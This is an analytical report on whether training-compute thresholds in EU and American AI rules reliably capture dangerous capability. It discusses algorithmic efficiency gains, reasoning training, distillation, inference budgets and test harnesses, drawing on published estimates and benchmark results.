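The more models a class contains, the more likely it is that at least one exceeds the boundary. In a class of 50 models with independent results, that chance is 64% if the boundary is correct and each model has a 2% chance of exceeding it. If each has a 4% chance, it is 87%. So if the boundary on the hacking exercises were 19 out of 40, just under the level that requires stronger safeguards, a regulator should expect some model in the class to reach 20. The boundary also doesn't show how far above it a model might score.

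A margin between the boundary and the dangerous level helps, but an outlier can score far above similar models. Zhang and colleagues cite a variant of Llama 3.2 1B that scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next-best scores among variants of the same base model were 36% and 8%. The outlier has "Benchmaxx" in its name, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that isolated spikes like this can come from training on the test or leaked answers, though they didn't investigate the cause.

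Researchers estimating what a competent developer can expect from a given compute budget have good reason to discount a model that scores far above others trained with similar compute. Improvements that work widely usually appear in several models, while an accident or a contaminated test produces a single high score. But the first model to benefit from a real advance may also stand alone until other developers copy the method, and a single model with a dangerous capability is enough to pose a risk. A safety analyst would therefore have to investigate the high score before discounting it.

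A higher percentile would leave fewer models above the boundary, but estimating it would take much more data. If none of n independent models reaches a dangerous level, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of similar models that would reach it is roughly 3/n. Showing that the share is below one in a thousand would therefore take about 3,000 models. Epoch AI's 2025 list had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. If none of them had reached a dangerous level, the limit would still have been about 9%, even assuming they were representative of future models.

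The thousands of leaderboard models can't fill this gap, because they were trained with too little compute. The largest base models that appear often in the data, the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1, took roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The best-supported part of the boundary is therefore below the EU threshold and far below the American one. Epoch AI's evaluations, by contrast, concentrate on frontier models and cover smaller ones less evenly, according to the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few data sets track one measure of capability across both smaller and frontier models.

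Zhang and colleagues fitted boundaries to a smaller set of frontier models, including closed ones. Scores on GPQA Diamond clearly rose with compute, but they found no gain from more compute on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition. Some of these models may already have been near the maximum score on the easier mathematics test, which would hide the effect of compute. But on this evidence, an analyst can't assume that a boundary fitted to open models will keep rising in the same way among the most capable ones.

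### Strong models with modest compute

Individual cases show that well-known models can differ in capability at similar compute, but they can't measure the overall spread. The clearest reversal within one company is GPT-5, which outperforms GPT-4.5 despite probably using less training compute. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. It expected the reversal to be temporary and OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5, but outsiders can't easily check this without compute estimates for the closed models of 2026.

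GPT-4.5 may also have been worse at coding than a smaller rival model, Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI found this. This is an outsider's view of what OpenAI thought, so it is weaker evidence than a published test.

According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year over the same period, but models trained with much more compute, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform the best models from other companies.

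If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, near the middle of the range calculated earlier, anything under three times that amount is below 6 × 10^25. GPT-4 and o3 would then both be in the class from 10^25 to 10^26, and most of the frontier progress between them would have occurred within that class. Much of the difference in capability between the two models comes from better methods over time, so it is greater than the spread among models released together. But an analyst who uses every known model in the class as a reference group would compare a new model with both GPT-4 and o3.

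Several capable open models used much less compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and describes both as near-frontier. Both estimates are at most half the EU threshold and a twentieth of the American one. The institute advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

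*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) shows that scores on a science benchmark and a mathematics benchmark rise with training compute overall. But DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 scored higher than older models trained with the same amount of compute.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a 2026 model, is close to the EU's compute threshold. According to DeepSeek, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active per token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. DeepSeek pre-trained both on more than 32 trillion tokens. Using 32 trillion, the 6 × N × D formula gives about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP for V4-Pro and 2.5 × 10^24 for V4-Flash. V4-Pro would need only about 6% more compute to pass the EU threshold, and its post-training or the tokens above 32 trillion could easily account for that. Its estimated compute is still only about a tenth of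 the American threshold.

V4-Pro was nevertheless one of the strongest open models of its time. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, reported in April that V4-Pro led the open-weight models on GDPval-AA, which tests models as agents on realistic work tasks. It scored 1,554, ahead of GLM-5.1 at 1,535 and Kimi K2.6 at 1,484. A filter at 10^26 FLOP would have missed V4-Pro.

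The two V4 models are in the same class if post-training adds little compute, and they show how much models within it can differ. V4-Pro used nearly four times as much pre-training compute as V4-Flash and scored well above it on the company's general index. On a test of factual knowledge that allows negative scores, V4-Pro scored −10 and V4-Flash −23. But when they didn't know an answer, V4-Pro gave a wrong one 94% of the time and V4-Flash 96%, so the extra compute made almost no difference to how often they admitted not knowing.

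## How quickly does a compute class change its meaning?

GPT-4 and o3 are probably in the same compute class, and much of the gap in capability between them comes from gains in algorithmic efficiency, which let a later model reach the same capability with less training compute. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, or train a better one with the same compute. The boundaries of a class are fixed in FLOP, so its newest models become more capable each year.

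Effective compute, which the early company frameworks used to schedule tests, is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. The word "algorithmic" is used loosely here, because most estimates of this gain also include the effect of better training data.

Aaron Scher's analysis for the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. Analysts can measure it from release dates, scores and compute estimates. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods, for a given growth in compute. It is harder to measure because analysts must estimate how the old methods would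 have performed with far more compute than anyone gave them.

Catch-up may well be faster. Later developers know that the level is achievable, may be able to copy the methods, and can train on the outputs of the first model to reach it. Catch-up matters most for a filter, because it lets models trained with little compute reach a dangerous level.

### From benchmark scores to an annual rate

A 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, the usual starting point, found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of such estimates, gives that estimate a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

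Newer estimates have to deal with benchmarks that go out of date. Models soon get nearly everything right on an easy test, while older models get almost nothing right on a hard one, so no single benchmark covers many years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

Here a is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers chose the values that best fitted 1,324 scores, using only models with results on at least four benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, because other models' scores link their benchmarks.

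The researchers then related capability to training compute C:

a = k × ln C + b

The slope k is what extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, because models in a family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every model with a known compute figure. Among the most capable models at each date, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore:

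e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This figure is very sensitive to the slope k, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. k was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and the estimates across the three families, including their confidence intervals, range from 1× to 50× a year. Other approaches in the same paper give central estimates of 2.7× and 20×. The lower one estimates k from all models together. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this approach attributes some of the improvement from better methods to compute.

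On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and o3 with high reasoning effort scores 2.51. At the average slope, a gain of 0.91 would take about 225 times as much compute. Since o3 probably used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, better methods and longer reasoning would account for a factor of at least 75. That factor would be about 30 with the Llama 2 slope and about 650 with the Llama 3.1 slope.

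As a rougher check, the researchers compared models of different dates whose training compute was within a factor of √2 of a chosen level. At a typical level, the best capability rose by 0.4 units a year. Ten times the compute corresponds to 0.39 units at the average slope, so a year of better methods raised capability about as much as moving up a whole compute class. The individual results ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year and came from no more than ten models each, so this check only weakly supports the main estimate.

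### The case for faster catch-up

Scher estimated how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, has fallen. For each of a series of scores, he fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. Results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. He expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

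His clearest example compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and did better. That is an 11-fold reduction, or about 47-fold at an annual rate, and it puts the better model one class lower. But the newer model generated about seven times as much text to complete the index's tests, so greater inference compute offset some of the reduction in training compute.

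In the comments, Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone*, disputed the high figures. He suggested that they were due to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which had used so much compute for their capabilities that they were easy to match with less. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still thought the method unreliable because its results varied so widely. Scher replied that even the low results were mostly above the threefold rate he had previously believed.

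Shah also argued that newer models are more likely to have trained on benchmark questions or on material chosen to raise benchmark scores. Scher accepted this as a limitation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides some indirect evidence of the size of this effect by comparing benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported with benchmarks they had not. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about twice the compute, but the difference could be due to chance. A one-off factor of two wouldn't explain much of a 16-fold yearly gain. However, this comparison would not detect the effect if a developer had trained for both kinds of benchmark.

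Reasoning training could explain more, because newer models are more likely to have it and to owe part of their scores to inference compute. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained roughly as much from reasoning as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute. Scher's line for an index score of 30 covers less than nine months, during which the compute needed for that score fell about sevenfold. If the first models on the line didn't reason and the later ones did, the switch to reasoning could account for the entire fall. That switch can happen only once, so it would then be a mistake to extend the line for several more years. Scher replied that inference is cheap enough for the distinction to matter little for catastrophic misuse, and cited a study in which AI-written exploits cost about $24 per success. Shah thought the cost still mattered for the tasks models currently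 do.

They also treated distillation differently. *A Rosetta Stone* leaves distilled models out of its main estimate because their training compute omits the work done by the larger model. Scher includes them because later developers can learn from existing models. Including them seems right for measuring catch-up, because a small model with a dangerous skill is no safer for having learned it from a larger one. Adding distilled models changed the estimate in *A Rosetta Stone* only from six to five times a year, but developers often don't say which models they distilled.

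Errors in compute estimates also push Scher's figure up. His method takes the lowest compute at each score, so it tends to select models with underestimated compute. An early version gave a figure of 200-fold a year because of a few wrong entries in Epoch AI's database. If ten equally capable models used the same compute and had "confident" estimates, the lowest of the ten estimates would on average be almost three times too low.

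Epoch AI's 2026 review gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for algorithmic progress in all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Anson Ho, who wrote the review and also led the work on *A Rosetta Stone*, presents this as a judgement that could easily shift. Some estimates seem to agree more closely, at three or four times a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that they measure different things, since some are about training and one is about the price of using a model. Their agreement is therefore little reason for confidence.

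### Where the gains come from

If methods became ten times more efficient every year, they would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' designs aren't that different. One explanation is better data. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), compared improvements in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with improvements in data over a similar period. They say a naive reading of their result is that most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. Beren makes a similar argument in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*.

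Developers choose data to improve particular skills, so the capabilities of a compute class can change faster for some skills than for others. If a developer replaces general web pages with mathematics problems, efficiency at mathematics may rise tenfold while efficiency at biology hardly changes. An average rate taken from general benchmarks could therefore be far too high or too low for hacking or weapons knowledge. Among open models, the capability boundary for hard mathematics rose while most of the others held steady.

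Another explanation is that some improvements help more at larger scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with the Transformer design, which almost all current models use, and with the older LSTM design. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly poor loss, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Most later changes to the Transformer gave less than a twofold gain each, and these gains hardly varied with scale.

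They estimate that efficiency rose 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year, when they extrapolate to the compute of notable 2023 models. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. On this account, efficiency seemed to rise steadily largely because developers kept increasing compute, and the same few ideas produced larger gains at larger scales.

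If that is right, models in a fixed compute class may improve in occasional jumps, when developers adopt a new design, and little in between. The measured rate also depends on which design they are compared with. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, successively larger Transformers of a newer type gain 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs but nothing relative to ordinary Transformers, because they remain twice as efficient as those.

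The researchers' largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and their extrapolation spans a factor of about 100,000 in compute. They ran no experiments on data and left out post-training. The result is a good reason to doubt a constant yearly rate, but it can't establish the rate for models at 10^25 FLOP.

### What 10^25 FLOP is worth after three years

If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, effective compute after t years is:

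effective compute = training compute × g^t

| Yearly gain | 10^25 FLOP after three years, in FLOP of the older methods | Compute then needed to match an older 10^25 FLOP model | Time for methods to gain as much as one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^28 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 12 months |

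If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a developer could match a three-year-old model trained at the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP with less than half of the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. Even if efficiency only triples each year, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have more effective compute than a three-year-old model at the American threshold.

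These figures are fragile because the calculation cubes an uncertain annual rate. Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 times a year becomes 8 to 125,000 times over three years. The calculation also assumes that the rate is constant over time and the same at every scale and for every skill, and that all developers have the same methods. Nobody knows how the older methods would have performed at 2 × 10^27 FLOP, because nobody has used them to train a model with that much compute. Catch-up rates are especially unsuitable for the second column, because a distilled model can reach its teacher's level with little compute, but the same method might not take a larger model far beyond the teacher.

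Models with fixed training budgets may still fall further behind the frontier, but *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that this depends on the measure. If a score has a maximum, such as 100% on a benchmark, models with a fixed budget eventually close the gap, provided that methods and hardware keep improving. On a measure without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap can persist or grow. But a capability threshold is a fixed level. If solving 20 of 40 hacking exercises is the dangerous level, a small model that solves 20 has reached the threshold, even if the best model by then can do much harder work.

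### Old models or too few models

An analyst who looks only at training FLOP and ignores release dates will put unlike models in the same class. Suppose the invented model Alder came out three years before Cedar, and Cedar used four times as much training compute. Cedar's effective compute would be 108 times Alder's if efficiency grew threefold a year, and 864 times if it grew sixfold. Alder's poor result on the hacking exercises would then be almost no evidence that Cedar is safe.

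Comparing only models released at about the same time would limit differences in methods, but would leave few models to compare. To keep those differences below a factor of two, the window would have to be under eight months if the yearly gain is threefold, and under five months if it is sixfold. If the 33 models that Epoch AI listed above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 had come out evenly over two years, a five-month window would hold about seven, some with very poor compute estimates. Even if none of the seven had a dangerous ability, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of similar models with that ability would be about 35%. For 2026, the group could be smaller and less representative because compute figures for closed models are missing.

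Keeping the older models and adjusting their compute for age would give a larger group, but the adjustment is very uncertain. For a model two years older than the one under review, we would divide training compute by 9 if the yearly gain is threefold and by 36 if it is sixfold. Epoch AI's wider range gives divisors from 4 to 2,500, a spread of almost three classes.

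## What raises capability without moving a model to a higher class?

Two models released in the same month with the same training compute can differ widely in capability. Developers can make a model more capable by training it to reason, training it on a stronger model's output, letting it use more compute when it answers, or connecting it to better software. Rules for counting training compute generally cover the first method, partly cover the second, and don't cover the last two.

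Even when the extra compute counts toward the training total, a small addition seldom changes a model's class. If models are spread evenly across a class on a logarithmic scale, 10% more training compute moves only about 4% of them over the upper boundary, 20% more moves 8%, and doubling it moves 30%.

### Reasoning training

Reasoning training is mostly reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding exercises. The model attempts each problem several times, writing out the intermediate steps. The training program rewards the attempts that end in a correct answer and adjusts the parameters to make similar attempts more likely.

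OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known example. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, while o1-high (o1 at its highest reasoning effort) scored 77%. On MATH Level 5, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. An extra 10% moves a model only about 4% of the way across a class. But GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, so a 29-point gain would normally take a model more than two classes higher. Some of that gain came from o1-high's longer answers, which use more inference compute.

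R1-Zero, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, scored 10% on AIME 2024 at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 training steps. According to Epoch AI, this training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studied how reinforcement learning changes small models that have learned chess. On easy puzzles, the training mainly made the models more likely to choose correct moves they already tended to choose. On hard puzzles, it could bring out correct moves the models had almost never chosen, although it also reinforced some wrong ones. The chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt rose substantially, but for the larger models, the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts barely changed. Much of the benefit was therefore greater reliability, so a tester who gives a model many attempts before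 reinforcement learning may already see some of what that training would bring out.

Developers have since put more compute into reasoning training, but outsiders don't know how much. The Decoder reports that OpenAI said it used ten times as much reasoning compute for o3 as for o1, but OpenAI didn't give absolute numbers. Assuming the two models had similar base models, if o1's reasoning training took 1% as much compute as its pre-training, o3's would have taken 10%. If o1's took 10%, o3's would have taken as much compute as its pre-training.

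The evidence for 2026 is also thin. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the newsletter SemiAnalysis, wrote that the leading companies were concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes coding software, said reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pre-training the base model. The article concludes that the same is now true at frontier companies in general, but one secondhand case can't establish that. OpenAI credits its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to large efforts in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is compatible with almost any division of compute. There seems to be no published figure for reinforcement learning's share of training compute for any closed frontier model of 2026.

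If reinforcement learning now takes as much compute as pre-training, it doubles a model's total training compute. Reinforcement learning also makes that total harder for outsiders to estimate. In a study of research spending, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating text. An outsider who assumes 30% for a stage that ran at 10% will estimate three times the compute it actually used.

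### Distillation and synthetic data

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from the token that actually came next. In distillation, the student model can also learn from the probabilities that a teacher model assigned to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "doctor" 50%, "nurse" 30% and "piano" almost nothing, the student learns about all three words from one example, so it can learn more from each FLOP of its own training.

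An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. According to Epoch AI's essay, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train. At the same compute ratio, a student of the invented model Birch (5 × 10^25 FLOP) would take 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which would put it one class lower and well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. But BERT was tiny by current standards, and the ratio may not hold for frontier models.

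Few recent measurements show how much distillation raises capability. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from the larger Behemoth, which shows that leading developers use the method but not how much they gain from it. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, reports that a distilled model with 4 billion parameters resembled ordinary models with at least 13 billion on one measure. That measure describes how two abilities improve together rather than how strong they are, so the result is weak evidence of a gain in capability.

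Benchmarks may also exaggerate the gains from distillation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) observes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A student model that matches its teacher's score on a short test may still do worse than the teacher on long or unfamiliar tasks.

Synthetic data can supply material that is rare on the web, such as worked solutions with every step explained, and developers can discard solutions that fail a check. GPT-4o, a stronger model than phi-4, wrote much of phi-4's synthetic data. Generating this data took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, so counting it would move phi-4 only a tenth of the way across a class. That total would still exclude the compute used to train GPT-4o.

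Nobody seems to have isolated how much synthetic data adds to the capability of frontier models. Developers now use models to produce more than training text. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used them to generate practice environments with tools, tasks and grading rules. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In both cases, some of the compute that improved the final model went into running or training other models.

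### Inference compute

Reasoning training raises capability partly because it lets a model make good use of longer answers. Toby Ord, a philosopher, compared the gains from inference compute and reinforcement learning using a chart that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. On those slopes, matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI agrees that longer outputs account for much of the gain but doubts the exact ratio, because the chart has no numbers on its compute axes and better training methods can make the slope much steeper.

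Running a model on one difficult task takes far less compute than training it. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^18 FLOP to process 10 million tokens. That is one five-millionth of 10^25 FLOP.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured what larger budgets achieve, using three models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They gave every model the same basic software and high token limits. When a model's working history grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the software stopped runs that kept repeating the same answer. The researchers ran each task ten times, and in five of those runs they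 told the model whether each answer was correct.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain from the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Work in a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
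| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Answers to medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely, with stated margins of 11.0 and 10.4 points, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference.

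McFadyen and colleagues also reused data from two tests of hacking ability, which covered a partly different set of models. The first test has 71 separate exercises, and all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The second simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Three of the five models were still improving on it at 100 million tokens, the oldest had stopped making progress, and the newest had levelled off after completing most of the attack.

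Allowing repeated answers also raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam, by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. Both figures count a question as solved if any answer was right, so they overstate the model's capability when the user can't recognise the right one. This matters less for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked.

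A single score at a fixed token budget can therefore rank models in the wrong order. Suppose Birch solves 8 hacking exercises with 1 million tokens and one more with each tenfold increase, while Cedar solves 6 and gains five with each increase. Birch leads at 1 million tokens, the two are level at about 3 million, and Cedar leads by 16 to 10 at 100 million. If the trend continued, Cedar would reach the threshold of 20 at about 630 million tokens, even though it scored below Birch at 1 million.

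McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking exercises. They also tended to start succeeding with fewer tokens, so a low token budget would probably shrink their lead over older models more often than reverse it. The researchers recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing generations at the same budget.

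*Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that a trained model outperformed its base model at one token limit but did worse at a higher one. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with reinforcement learning, limiting its answers to about 8,000 tokens. On AIME problems, the trained model scored 41.3 points higher than the base model at that limit but 22.3 points lower at 64,000 tokens. The base model kept improving as it wrote more, whereas the trained model had learned to work within the shorter limit. Training on easier problems, where fewer answers hit the limit, preserved more of the ability to use extra tokens.

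More inference compute can also change a model's balance of abilities. Amin compared GPT-5.4 at two inference-compute settings and found that the higher setting raised its science score by 7.8 points relative to what its coding results would predict. Both settings used the same parameters, so the training compute was also the same.

### Tools and test harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It passes the model information, carries out its actions and determines how much of the earlier work the model can still access. It may also provide tools such as web search or code execution. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude a far better coding assistant by giving it access to external tools and databases, without further training.

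ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, has measured a harness's effect unusually clearly. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories.

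| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost saving with the Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 53% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 44% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 60% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 54% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 51% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 34% |

The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from runs at different effort levels. At maximum effort, changing the harness raised the score by 36 points. Astra scored far higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

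The improvement didn't come from using more compute. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already suggested why. The official harness then in use discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

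Mixing harnesses can badly distort a comparison between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The gap on that harness is about 55 points rather than 92.

ARC Prize now publishes both results because they have different uses. A common harness is more useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions. The better harness is more informative for a safety threshold, since users can often get the same features through the developer's own products. ARC Prize also tried a third harness, in which Astra could write and run code, and it built its own maze solvers and planning programs. That result measures the model and its tools together, as people would use them.

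### Whether large pre-training still decides the outcome

A defender of compute thresholds could accept all of this and reply that these methods work best on models with large pre-training compute, so the models with the most training compute would still be the most capable and a threshold would catch them. Epoch AI partly takes this view in its essay. It expects the developers that use the most compute to keep producing the most capable models, and considers a strong base model necessary for effective reasoning training.

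*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* provides the best experimental support for this reply. The researchers varied the amounts of pre-training and reinforcement learning in chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, pre-training loss predicted final performance well. Models pre-trained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

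These models were extremely small. The largest pre-training budget in the chess study's main sweep was 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/150,000 of the EU threshold. The 6 × N × D formula gives about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP for the mathematics model, less than 1/8,000 of the threshold. The experiments also varied pre-training while holding most of the data and method fixed, whereas rival companies use different data and methods.

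The best split of compute also changed with scale. In the best runs of a chess model with 20 million parameters, the share of compute used for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds a somewhat different pattern in a simplified mathematical model of training. Pre-training gets the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning rises and then falls as the budget grows. Both studies suggest that better pre-training makes reinforcement learning more worthwhile, but neither establishes the best split for a model at 10^26 FLOP.

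There is less evidence for inference and tools. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models often make better use of large budgets. However, they compared models by release date rather than training compute, so the improvement could come from larger pre-training, better reasoning training or both. Astra's gain from a better harness doesn't settle the question either, because a proper test needs models with known and different amounts of pre-training.

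The reply is therefore plausible for reasoning training and largely untested for inference and harnesses. It also supports a filter only if smaller models stay below the dangerous level. R1-Zero gained 61 points on AIME over a base model well below the EU threshold, judging by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total for the related DeepSeek-R1. The smaller model would be just as capable even if a larger one would have gained more.

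### What a broader count could include

Reasoning training is the easiest mechanism to count because it happens in the developer's own training run. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) divides the compute for this training into generating attempts, updating the model, and running any reward model that judges the attempts. He recommends that researchers report this breakdown along with the total. With these figures, a regulator could distinguish two models that have the same total compute but very different amounts of reinforcement learning.

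A regulator could also give reasoning compute extra weight:

weighted compute = pre-training compute + w × reasoning compute

The weight on reasoning-training compute, w, is hard to choose. If early reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute, and reasoning training used 10% as much compute as pre-training, then w would be 90. If it used 1%, w would be 900. Some of that gain came from longer answers, and each additional FLOP of reasoning training probably adds less than the one before. A weight based on an early model such as o1 could therefore be far too high for a model that used half its training compute for reinforcement learning.

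A broader rule could count the compute for running a teacher or generating synthetic data, provided the developer keeps records. Counting the teacher's training is harder. Suppose a student with 8 billion parameters trains on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^23 FLOP, and its teacher's training took 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding the two figures would put the student in the teacher's class, even if it learned only a little from the teacher. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would avoid this, but each student's total would then fall whenever the developer trained another. A company that distils a rival's closed model may not know the teacher's compute.

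A training-compute total can't include inference, because users decide after training how much compute to use for it. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that neither the threshold in the EU AI Act nor the one in the revoked American executive order covers inference. A regulator could ask a company for the total inference compute it supplies to users, but that total could be the same for a billion short answers as for a few very long attempts at a difficult task. With an open-weight model, users can run those long attempts on their own hardware, where the developer can't see them.

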